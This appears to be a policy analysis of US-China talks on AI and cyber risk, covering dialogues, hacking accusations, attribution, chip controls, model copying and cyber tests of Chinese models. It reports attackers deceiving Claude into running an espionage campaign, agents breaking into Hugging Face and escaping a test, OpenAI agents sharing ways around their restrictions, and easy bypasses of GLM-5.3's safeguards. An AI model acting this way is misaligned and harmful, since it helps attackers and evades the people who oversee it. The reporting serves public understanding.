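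The dialogue's main joint product is a glossary of AI terms, first published in August 2024. It mostly lists the two governments' definitions side by side instead of merging them. The glossary would be useful to anyone drafting rules for an incident channel, because the governments have not yet defined an incident.

### The scientists' dialogues

The nonprofit Safe AI Forum organises the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together scientists from China, the West and elsewhere. The dialogues began near Oxford in 2023 and continued in Beijing and Venice in 2024 and in Shanghai in July 2025, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the participants. All three have won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

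Their Beijing statement of March 2024 set "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including autonomously carrying out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. The agents that entered Hugging Face did limited damage, but they showed that systems can now do most of what the scientists wanted to prevent. The Venice statement, reproduced in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, calls for incident reporting and would require developers to show their own country's authorities that their systems will not cross such lines.

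Experts with close government ties also met in Thailand in May 2024, around the time of the official talks in Geneva, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* (May 2026), Jiang mentioned several China-US dialogues that were discussing how AI might trigger a nuclear crisis.

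### What the experts propose on hacking

AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) summarises proposals that two members of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue published in September 2026. Melanie Sisson of Brookings would let only humans start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University would forbid AI to attack nuclear command systems autonomously and would protect energy, finance and healthcare. He also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents.

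Xiao, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, suggests voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. She would start with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies and build a fuller crisis channel later. On the day the two presidents met in Washington, her colleague Sun Chenghao called for arrangements that the official texts leave out. These would name the responsible departments, specify which incidents require notification and bring officials together with technical experts, according to China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026).

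Other experts doubt that such measures would be enough. Zheng Lefeng, replying to Chan, argues that AI is too cheap and widespread for two countries to contain its misuse alone. AsiaOne cites Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who questions the value of hotlines because Chinese officials refused American calls about the suspected spy balloon in February 2023. She thinks nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. Xiao's contact points could face the same problem.

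### Do governments listen?

The best case that unofficial dialogues influence governments is the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. In April 2024, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reported that the American and Chinese teams agreed humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle seven months later. Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official who led the American team, said he was proud of this. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helped pay for the dialogue, went further and credited the dialogue's glossary.

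The dates don't support giving Brookings that much credit. The United States, Britain and France had already stated the principle in 2022. In November 2023, an outside expert said the White House wanted to engage China on limiting AI in nuclear command, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later wrote in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the statement took more than a year to negotiate. The official effort was therefore under way before Brookings published its text.

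The private rounds since 2019 could still have helped, especially in Beijing, where Sullivan found officials sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk. But no public document shows that an official took the idea from the dialogue. Sullivan calls Track II talks valuable but says they are no substitute for direct talks between governments, and he does not credit any dialogue with the statement.

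The Geneva meeting, which followed five years of unofficial dialogue, is evidence that such dialogue does not strongly influence official talks. Weeks beforehand, Brookings had published a list of subjects the governments could usefully discuss, including AI-enabled attacks on hospitals and power grids. Ryan Hass, who helps run the dialogue, later called the meeting "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda.

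The record is even weaker on hacking. In 2021 the Carnegie Endowment and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies published a joint report on cyberattacks that could affect nuclear command systems. Jiang, who has taken part in several such dialogues, writes that the points Track II experts made on this risk "were not reflected in US-China policy outcomes". The incident channel that the two countries agreed to in September 2026 resembles the crisis contacts that outside experts have suggested, but the countries had already set up a cybercrime hotline in 2016, so officials probably did not need a think tank to suggest the idea.

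David Edelman, a former American official and participant in the Brookings dialogue, says in *From Geneva* that officials lack time for long studies, and that outsiders can explore ideas that governments remain free to disown. That is plausible, but this deniability makes the dialogues' influence almost impossible to prove, since a government that borrows an idea doesn't have to say so.

The participants' independence is also questionable. Many of the Americans are former officials, and Tsinghua is a state university whose scholars have limited freedom to contradict Beijing. Forrest made his fortune selling Australian iron ore, mostly to China, so he has a financial interest in calm relations. No public evidence suggests that he shaped the experts' conclusions, however. Brookings says its publications represent only their authors' views.

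IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* warns that experts in these talks may spread knowledge that makes AI more dangerous or reveal what their country's systems can do. This matters most for hacking, where useful technical details can also enable attacks. Xiao writes that American and Chinese researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet directly, and that they need to be able to meet without fearing trouble over future travel. She suggests holding the meetings online or in third countries.

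## Can two states that hack each other agree on limits?

The United States and China have accepted limits on hacking when those limits required them to give up little. Both have promised not to steal trade secrets for their companies, and in 2015 both endorsed United Nations norms against damaging other countries' critical infrastructure. Neither has offered to stop spying on the other, or to give up secret access to networks that it might want to shut down in a war. Most of the limits that experts now propose for AI would leave spying and secret access alone. Such limits are easier to agree on, but they would stop few of the intrusions that each country complains about.

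### Spying, stealing for companies and preparing for war

In espionage, a government copies information, such as diplomatic messages, weapons designs or phone records, for its own use. International law doesn't clearly forbid this, and neither Washington nor Beijing wants a rule that would.

Commercial cyber theft uses the same methods as espionage, but the stolen files go to companies. Both governments renounced such theft in 2015, and the United States gave up little by doing so.

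Pre-positioning means getting into a power, water or telephone network in peacetime and staying there, so that the armed forces can disrupt the network in a war. Chinese planners who expect a war over Taiwan would like to be able to cut the power to American ports. American planners think similarly. In a 2012 directive, which Snowden later leaked, Obama told officials to draw up a list of foreign targets for cyber operations.

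This kind of access is very hard to bargain over because it works only while it is secret. A government that offered to give up its access to a particular power grid would have to reveal it, and the other side could then remove it without giving anything in return.

The victim of a hack often can't tell espionage from pre-positioning for sabotage, because the same access can be used for either. For example, an intruder with an administrator's password at a water company can read the files or stop the pumps.

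### What Washington accuses Beijing of

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group that the US government says pre-positions itself in American infrastructure for China. In February 2024, US agencies reported that the group had broken into communications, energy, transport and water networks and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies inferred the group's purpose largely from its choice of targets. For example, it spent about 300 days inside the utility that supplies electricity and water to Littleton, Massachusetts, a target with little intelligence value.

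In December 2023 the United States disrupted the botnet of hijacked routers that the group used to hide its traffic, but the group built another. It used the new network, which researchers call Silent Train, to get into hundreds of critical infrastructure networks, according to *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026). Sources cited in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) said Energy Department facilities were among those affected.

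China's national virus response centre claimed in 2024 that Volt Typhoon was an American invention and blamed a criminal gang for the intrusions. But The Wall Street Journal reported that at a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024, Chinese officials linked the infrastructure hacks to American support for Taiwan. The Americans present took this as an indirect admission. The report is the most revealing public evidence of the group's purpose, but it relies on unnamed American officials, and the Chinese remarks were ambiguous.

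Salt Typhoon, another group, broke into at least nine American telephone and internet companies. It took call records, listened to some calls by people in politics and reached the systems that the companies use for court-ordered wiretaps. In August 2025 the United States and a dozen allies linked the hacking to three Chinese technology companies that they said supplied China's military and intelligence services. China denies involvement. On the public evidence this was espionage, of a kind the NSA would count as a success if it had done the same to China. No agreement between the two countries forbids it.

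In November 2025 Anthropic reported the first large espionage campaign run mostly by AI. The attackers told Claude that it was working for a security firm on a legitimate test. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work of attacking about thirty companies and government agencies, while people made perhaps four to six decisions per target. The attacks succeeded in a few cases, and Claude sometimes invented passwords that did not work. Anthropic was highly confident that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, but the Chinese embassy in Washington denied involvement. Outside security researchers criticised Anthropic for not publishing the technical evidence behind its judgement.

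The American accusations continued throughout 2026. On 26 August the Justice Department announced that it had seized internet domains used by QTFY, a hacking group that the FBI says works for a private company in Nanjing. Its customers include China's Ministry of State Security and the PLA, according to *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* (Uren, 2026). An FBI affidavit alleges that the group hacked several targets in September 2024, including three national laboratories and the National Institutes of Health. A US advisory also describes failed attempts to hack the Senate and a hospital in March 2026.

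In early December, American officials told The New York Times that hackers tied to China were probably behind break-ins at several agencies. *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) lists the FBI's National Crime Information Center, the Agriculture Department and systems used by the CIA as likely victims. The hackers used ARTEX, the free AI tool behind many of the autumn's attacks. The extent of the damage is unclear. *China-linked hackers suspected of ARTEX AI-assisted breaches of CIA platform* (Bureau of AI, 2026) reports that the CIA platform was unclassified and held publicly available information, and that the Chinese embassy rejected the allegations.

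### What Beijing accuses Washington of

China's most serious public charge concerns the National Time Service Center near Xi'an, which sets the country's official time. Banks, power grids and telephone networks need accurate clocks, so an attacker who shifted the time could disrupt them all at once.

On 19 October 2025 the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of attacking the centre. It said the NSA had stolen data from employees' phones from March 2022 through a flaw in a foreign brand's messaging service. According to the ministry, the NSA then used stolen passwords to enter the centre's computers and, from August 2023, deployed 42 hacking tools, some of them against the system that produces the time signal. A Chinese government security centre published a technical account the same day.

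After the QTFY announcement, foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian cited this case as proof that the United States was preparing "potential large-scale destructive operations" (Feng, 2026, *China rejects US cyber smear*). Lin said Washington had never responded to the charge. The United States rarely confirms or denies its own operations.

In April 2025 police in Harbin also named three people as NSA agents and accused them of attacking the Asian Winter Games, which the city had hosted that February. In September 2026 American newspapers reported that the NSA planned a new internal organisation devoted to China. A Chinese analyst quoted in Global Times' *NSA’s reported restructuring with China-focused organization signals shift toward ‘systemic competition’* (2026) warned that such work could steadily erode trust.

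The public evidence against China is stronger. It includes sworn affidavits, technical details that private companies can check, and the agreement of allied governments. No independent investigator outside China has confirmed the account of the attack on the time centre. But this comparison favours the United States regardless of who hacks more, because most of the large security companies that publish such research are American or allied and have little incentive to expose the NSA. Snowden's documents showed that the agency hacked Chinese networks on a large scale, so the charge about the time centre is plausible but unproven.

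### Why attribution is slow and disputed

Attribution means working out and saying publicly who carried out a cyberattack. Investigators compare the intruder's programs, servers and habits with earlier cases, and ask who would want the stolen files. The best proof often comes from spying on the attackers. Governments are reluctant to publish that proof because the attackers would learn how they had been watched. The accused government can then say that the charge lacks evidence, as Lin did about QTFY.

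Attackers also hide where they are. A Chinese group can send its traffic through hijacked home routers in Ohio, so the victim sees only an American address. *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing "Silent Train" relay network* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the group's Silent Train network changed its relays constantly. Volt Typhoon's earlier botnet ran for almost two years before the US disrupted it, and another botnet, Raptor Train, ran for more than four. The US Department of Justice's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet* put Raptor Train at more than 200,000 devices. These disruptions don't last. Lumen, an American network company cited by Uren, found that a botnet related to Volt Typhoon's first one had more than doubled in size since the 2023 operation.

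Contractors make it harder to say whether a government ordered an attack. In March 2025, US prosecutors charged eight employees of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking company, along with two police officers, over break-ins from about 2016 to 2023 (US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Charges 12 Chinese Contract Hackers and Law Enforcement Officers*). Prosecutors said the company sometimes acted on orders and sometimes broke in on its own initiative, then tried to sell what it found.

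Hackers can also plant false clues to mislead investigators. In 2018 Russian military hackers disrupted the Winter Olympics in South Korea with a program built to look like North Korea's work.

Accusers also make mistakes. Two days after announcing the QTFY case, the Justice Department corrected its statement, which had described the Senate, the Federal Reserve and NASA as victims. *US officials revise claims that government agencies were hacked by Chinese* (Vicens and Satter, 2026) reports that the hackers had targeted all the agencies but compromised only some. NASA had kept them out by installing an update. The error was in a press release and the affidavit was correct, so the case against QTFY still stands, but a similar mistake in the first hours of a military crisis could do real harm.

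### When the attacker is an agent or a copied model

AI removes some of the clues that investigators have relied on to identify hackers. Human hackers reuse their own code, make characteristic mistakes and mostly work office hours in their own time zone. An AI agent can work all night, and thousands of unrelated people may be using the same one.

ARTEX can run on almost any AI model, including Claude, GPT, Kimi and DeepSeek. The FBI found that attackers mostly chose DeepSeek's models, which are cheap and rarely refuse (Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*), so the use of a Chinese model is not evidence that an attacker is Chinese. A Chinese engineer wrote ARTEX, but that is not evidence either, because criminals and several governments can download the same copies. In December the FBI published 102 internet addresses and ARTEX's technical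 fingerprints (Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*), which help a hospital recognise the tool but not identify the person using it.

The company that runs a model can sometimes identify the user. Anthropic discovered the 2025 campaign because the attackers were using Claude on its machines. No company has usage records when attackers run a downloaded copy of an open-weight model. Even a commercial provider's account records can mislead investigators, because the attackers may be using someone else's access key. Amazon found groups linked to China using ARTEX to steal access keys for AI models, then using those keys to carry out more thefts.

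An AI agent acting without orders creates a different problem. Under international law, a state is generally responsible for what its own agencies do and for private hackers it directs or controls, but usually not for a company's accident. If an American laboratory's agent broke into a Chinese power company, Washington could truthfully say it had not ordered the break-in. But Beijing would find this hard to believe, because both governments have spent years denying or ignoring accusations that were probably true.

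Failures that are not attacks can be mistaken for them. In the week before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the United States had a large Microsoft 365 outage, a nationwide halt to flights that lasted hours, and problems at several big banks. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) notes that officials linked none of the outages to ARTEX. The same failures during a confrontation over Taiwan would have looked very much like the work of Volt Typhoon.

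### What the two countries already accepted at the UN

In 2015 government experts from twenty countries, including the United States and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for state behaviour in cyberspace. The UN General Assembly then called on all its members to be guided by them, and both countries reaffirmed them in 2021. China still appeals to such rules. In August Lin said the two countries should "take the lead" in observing them, according to Global Times' *US statement lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their head* (2026).

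| The norm, in brief | How practice departs from it |
|---|---|
| Do not intentionally damage critical infrastructure or impair its service to the public, contrary to international law | Each country accuses the other of preparing to do this; neither has publicly shown that the other has already done it |
| Do not knowingly let others use your territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts | The US says Chinese companies run botnets for years with official customers; China says the US is the main source of attacks on it |
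| Answer appropriate requests for help from a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack | Lin complains of American silence about the time centre; neither country has published a record of requests answered |
| Report vulnerabilities responsibly and share remedies | Both governments learn of flaws early and can keep some for their own hackers |
| Cooperate against criminal and terrorist use of computer networks | The two countries' regular cybercrime dialogue stopped after 2017 |

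The infrastructure norm leaves a large gap. It forbids intentional damage, which doesn't include an intruder waiting inside a power company's network or an accident caused by an AI agent. American officials treat Volt Typhoon as a violation, and the threat it poses certainly goes against the norm's purpose, but China could accept the norm as written and keep its access, as could the United States.

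Anyone who proposes new limits for AI has to explain why they would work better than these. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University makes a good case that a system for reporting AI incidents can work without strategic trust, as long as both countries accept that they are vulnerable (Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). The argument is weaker for limits, because a government that gives up a weapon depends on its rival to do the same, whereas one that sends a warning protects itself from blame.

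### Keeping AI away from nuclear command

Of the proposed limits, the one on attacking nuclear command systems is the most likely to be agreed. These systems are the warning sensors, computers and communication links through which leaders would learn of an attack and order a response. Jiang would forbid autonomous AI attacks on them, and Sisson would require a human to start any attack that uses AI.

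The limit would require each side to give up the ability to disrupt the other's launch orders at machine speed. Neither would lose much, because a government that thinks it is losing control of its nuclear weapons may use them while it can. The limit would also build on the 2024 statement about nuclear weapons.

The main difficulty is that some satellites and communication links carry orders for both nuclear and conventional forces. In a war, each military would want to attack the other's conventional communications, and an agent told to do so could reach nuclear command systems without anyone intending it. The governments could solve this by listing the protected systems, but neither wants to reveal to the other which systems those are. Both proposals would also leave spying legal, and the defender may not be able to tell a spying agent from an attacking one.

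### Hospitals, banks and power grids

Jiang and Sisson would both extend their limits to other vital infrastructure. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment proposed a similar limit in 2017, before today's AI. Under it, states would promise not to tamper with financial institutions' data, since false bank balances in one country could start a panic in others.

Some targets would be much harder to give up than others. Neither military gains much by shutting down a hospital, and deliberate attacks on hospitals in war are already illegal. Sparing banks would deprive both countries of a means of coercion, but both would also suffer in a financial panic. Energy would be far harder to agree on, because armies have bombed power stations for a century and China would lose much of the access that Volt Typhoon is accused of gaining. A deal that covers hospitals and banks but not energy is therefore more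 likely than one that covers all three.

The best argument against such a deal is that both countries already promised in 2015 not to damage any of these services. A new rule against AI-run attacks might suggest that attacks run by people are acceptable. Negotiators could avoid this by reaffirming the 2015 promise in the same text. They would still have to decide whether the rule covers spying. If it doesn't, an operation such as QTFY's alleged attempt on an American hospital would still be allowed, and the hospital would still have to treat the intruder as a danger to its patients.

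### Human approval for destructive operations

Sisson's proposal is one version of the broader idea that a person should have to approve any cyberattack meant to destroy something. According to Bessent, the presidents agreed in Shenzhen to a similar idea about military decisions, but there is no agreed text.

Both militaries would lose some speed, and the United States would have to change its rules. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons requires human judgement over the use of force but explicitly exempts cyber operations. China has published no comparable rule.

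Human approval is a weak control, however, if nobody can predict what follows. In 2017 Russian military hackers chose to release a destructive program called NotPetya against Ukraine, but it spread around the world, paralysed the Danish shipping company Maersk and cost businesses about $10 billion. An AI agent's effects are even harder to predict because it chooses its own route to the target and may break other systems on the way. People approved the main steps of the campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, so even a fairly strict rule requiring approval would have changed little about it.

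A useful rule would have to specify what the person overseeing an AI agent must know and decide, such as which systems the agent may enter and when it must stop. American and Chinese officers could each adopt such a rule for their own safety, since a runaway attack can also hit the attacker's own country.

### Working together against criminals

Xi wants more joint work against online fraud, and Chan wants the two countries to share what they know about criminals who misuse AI. This seems like the easiest subject to agree on, because neither government would have to give up a weapon.

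The United States would still have to reveal some of what it can detect. The most serious objection is that China would have to investigate hackers who may also work for its own ministries. In 2020 American prosecutors charged five Chinese men with breaking into more than a hundred companies, including video game firms they robbed for profit. One had boasted of his connections to the Ministry of State Security. Asking China for help in such a case could mainly serve to warn the suspect.

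Washington is now creating its own overlap between private and state hacking. Uren reports that in August 2026 the Trump administration decided to recruit private companies to hack cybercriminals. If one of these companies broke into a criminal's server in Shanghai, Beijing would have reason to treat the break-in as an attack by the US government.

Cooperation is more promising against gangs in other countries that steal from both Americans and Chinese, but even there the record is mixed. In October 2025 the United States charged Chen Zhi, the Chinese-born head of a Cambodian conglomerate, with running compounds where forced workers defrauded people online, and moved to seize about $15 billion of his bitcoin. The following January Cambodia sent him to China. Both countries had wanted him in custody, but by then China's virus response centre had suggested that the American government obtained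 the bitcoin by hacking in 2020.

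## How do disputes over chips, copied models and open weights affect agreement?

Disputes over chips, copied models and open weights have not stopped the United States and China from agreeing to warn each other about AI incidents, but they hinder almost any more ambitious agreement. A promise to test models before release, or to withhold those that are best at hacking, would affect whose companies sell more AI. Each government suspects the other of using safety to give its own companies an advantage.

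### Chips and rented computing

Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months, and the leading supplier is the American company Nvidia. Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has restricted sales of the most powerful chips to China to limit the computing power available to Chinese developers.

The Trump administration relaxed the controls in December 2025, letting Nvidia sell China the H200, which is not Nvidia's best chip, in return for 25% of the proceeds. According to Khalid, Beijing then told customs officers not to admit the chips and told Chinese companies to pause their orders. AsiaOne reports that Bessent said on 20 November that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence and that orders were few. He thinks China is "probably many years behind" in making its own.

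Chinese companies could also use the best chips by renting time on them in other countries. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes the case of Megaspeed International, a data centre company in Singapore suspected of selling such access.

The Commerce Department moved against renting with a rule that it filed on 16 November. A law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the main terms:

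- Anyone exporting advanced chips, to any country, needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China.
- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. About 760 H200s would reach that level.
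- Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.
- Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand now need a licence too, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

The rule is in force, but the department is taking comments until 19 January and could still change it. The rule also formally abolished a control on exporting model weights that Joe Biden's administration wrote in January 2025 and Trump's never enforced.

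These controls may slow the development of future Chinese models, but they do very little about the autumn's cyberattacks, because a criminal who has downloaded a model can run it on a few chips rather than 760.

China regards the controls as containment, an attempt to hold back its economy in the name of security. Roytburg reports that loosening them was among Xi's main requests in September, and that Pakistan warned the UN Security Council that week against safety measures becoming "instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 countries.

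The charge of containment is partly fair, since the controls are meant to slow Chinese AI. Washington replies that the same chips serve China's armed forces, though neither argument has much to do with preventing accidents. In April, the House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026) accused Beijing of using legal and illegal means to build up its AI industry, partly to strengthen its military.

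The new rule has one direct connection to the AI talks through Bessent, who runs the Treasury and leads the American side of the talks. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Bessent is therefore well placed to offer to ease the rule in return for concessions in the talks. That is useful if Washington wants a larger bargain, but dangerous if Beijing decides to hold up the incident channel until it gets concessions on chips.

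### China's own export controls

China proposed its own AI export controls on 16 October 2026. The draft lists 23 AI technologies, some involving models, agents and computing clusters. It would cover deploying a restricted model abroad but not foreigners' use of one through a website or app, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

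These controls could slow cooperation. A Chinese laboratory that wanted to explain to an American one how its agent had escaped a test might have to ask the ministry first, just as the American laboratory might have to ask the Commerce Department. But the draft could also give Beijing a legal way to delay a model that was too good at hacking, if publishing a new model's weights counts as an open-source export. It is unclear whether officials intend to use the licences for this.

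### How copying a model works

To distil a rival's model, a developer sends it many questions, keeps the best answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. Worked solutions to difficult programming problems are especially valuable. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model when the competitor's terms of service forbid it. Developers regularly distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones without objection.

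MeriTalk puts the number of questions in the tens of thousands, but the alleged campaigns are much larger. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In April the White House alleged "industrial-scale" campaigns.

The accusations became threats on 21 July, when Bessent said the United States could impose sanctions if it found that foreign models were "stealing from US companies", according to Global Times' *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026). The next day Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of secretly using Anthropic's Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. In early September US agencies named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. On 20 November a joint report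 by two congressional committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress relied on abilities extracted from American models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

### The evidence of copying

The charge about Kimi K3 is the weakest. Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 on 1 July, and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute, whom Khalid quotes, said there was "not even frankly time" to collect the answers, train such a large model and release it. Moonshot credits its own design, and the administration had published no proof by mid-September. Moonshot may still have copied older Claude models, as Anthropic alleged in February.

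Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). But one model can resemble another for innocent reasons, for instance because the internet now contains a lot of text that Claude and ChatGPT wrote.

Account records are better evidence, because thousands of accounts sending coordinated questions are hard to explain innocently. But the companies that hold those records compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders cannot check the records. Large-scale copying probably took place, but that does not show how much it helped. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI argues that if copying answers were enough, every laboratory would already be at the frontier.

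China rejects the accusation. Its commerce ministry said on 27 July that Washington had ignored how close together the Chinese and American models were released, and that some Chinese models already performed at the highest level (Xinhua's *La Chine exhorte les Etats-Unis à cesser de menacer de sanctions* (2026)). It also countered that "many US AI companies have distilled Chinese models" (Asharq Al-Awsat's *China Criticizes US 'Smearing, Sanction Threats' Against Chinese AI Firms* (2026)). When the US agencies named the six companies, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that she had not read the reports but that China's progress came from self-reliance and open cooperation (Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026)).

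Copying matters for cybersecurity because a model trained on another's answers can pick up some of its skill at hacking without the filters and account checks that the original developer runs alongside the model. An agreement could address this without settling who copied whom, by requiring safeguards on any model with such skills. Sanctions would make this harder. If the Treasury blacklisted Moonshot, an American laboratory could hardly work with it on safeguards.

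### What a published model gives away

A model refuses to help a hacker partly because its developer trained it to refuse. Anyone who has the weights can train it further until it stops refusing, which costs a few thousand dollars in computing, according to the House report. A downloaded model also lacks the filters and account checks used with a closed model, and nobody can recall the copies.

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then published them under a licence that lets almost anyone use and change the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

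The two weeks achieved little. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got around the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. The same techniques failed against Claude with its safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor that sells closed models, but they acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can also help defenders.

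The case for open models is also strong. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone, and researchers can examine it. Open models are also cheap, which matters most in poorer countries, and no foreign government can switch them off. In June, Anthropic's customers worldwide lost access to two models overnight after a letter from Washington. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council in September that the greater risk was control of AI by a few companies and countries.

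China also has commercial reasons for openness. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, says low prices bring users, whose improvements attract more users. By March, developers had published more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face. The House report says China has a deliberate plan to make other countries dependent on its technology, but concedes that the United States has no competitive open alternative at the price customers want.

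A limit on publishing weights would hurt Chinese companies much more than American ones, whose best models are already closed. Beijing would probably see such a limit as another form of containment unless it got something in return, and the obvious request would be chips.

### How good are the Chinese models at hacking?

In July the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly tested Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the results.

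One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, and it earns credit for each stage it completes, up to running arbitrary code on the target. The other test is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The model starts inside the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

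| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| ExploitBench flaws taken to the last stage, out of 41 | Not reported | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on the network, out of 10 attempts | Not reported | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

*China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) is the source of the American average on ExploitBench. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would get less help from those models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The simulated network was also easier to attack than a real one, because nobody was defending it and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

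These results showed a clear American lead in July, but it amounted to only a few months. CAISI had found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as good at hacking as an Anthropic model from February (CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026)). In September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model yet at cyber tasks. The security company Irregular then tested GLM-5.3 on 13 complex attacks, and the model completed three at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

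On 8 December the British institute reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences (UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026)). Neither model completed the hardest network. Kimi reached this level even though Moonshot had removed hacking material from its training data. Mythos 5 is one of the models that the US government forced off the market in June, and five months later anyone could download a model of similar ability.

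In July UK AISI estimated that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, and it thinks the gap has broadly held since. American safeguards on a new model therefore give defenders a few months to fix their systems before attackers can get a similar model without safeguards.

### Whose models do the attackers use?

Bessent says Chinese models are dangerous because they lack guardrails. On 12 November, at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, he cited hackers who had turned off the refrigerators in 150 French grocery stores in October, and said, "That was a Chinese model."

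Bessent offered no public technical evidence, as Yin (2026) points out in *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Three days earlier, France had blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Bessent and the French could both be right, since anyone, including Iranians, can download a Chinese model.

His broader claim has better support. Attackers using ARTEX mostly chose DeepSeek's models, and the House report cites press accounts that the attacks on South Korean banks used a DeepSeek model. The government tests confirm that Chinese safeguards are weak.

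The usual reply is that the best-known incidents, such as the Hugging Face break-in and the 2025 spying campaign, involved American models. Khalid adds that in spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over an abandoned German software wiki and posted there about 18,000 times, sharing ways to get around their restrictions.

That is a good argument against the idea that the danger comes only from China, but it does not refute Bessent. Criminals do use Chinese models, and American accidents are the best known partly because American laboratories publish theirs. An agreement limited to stray agents would suit Beijing, while Washington would be happier with one that covered only open weights.

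### Who gets the tools for defence?

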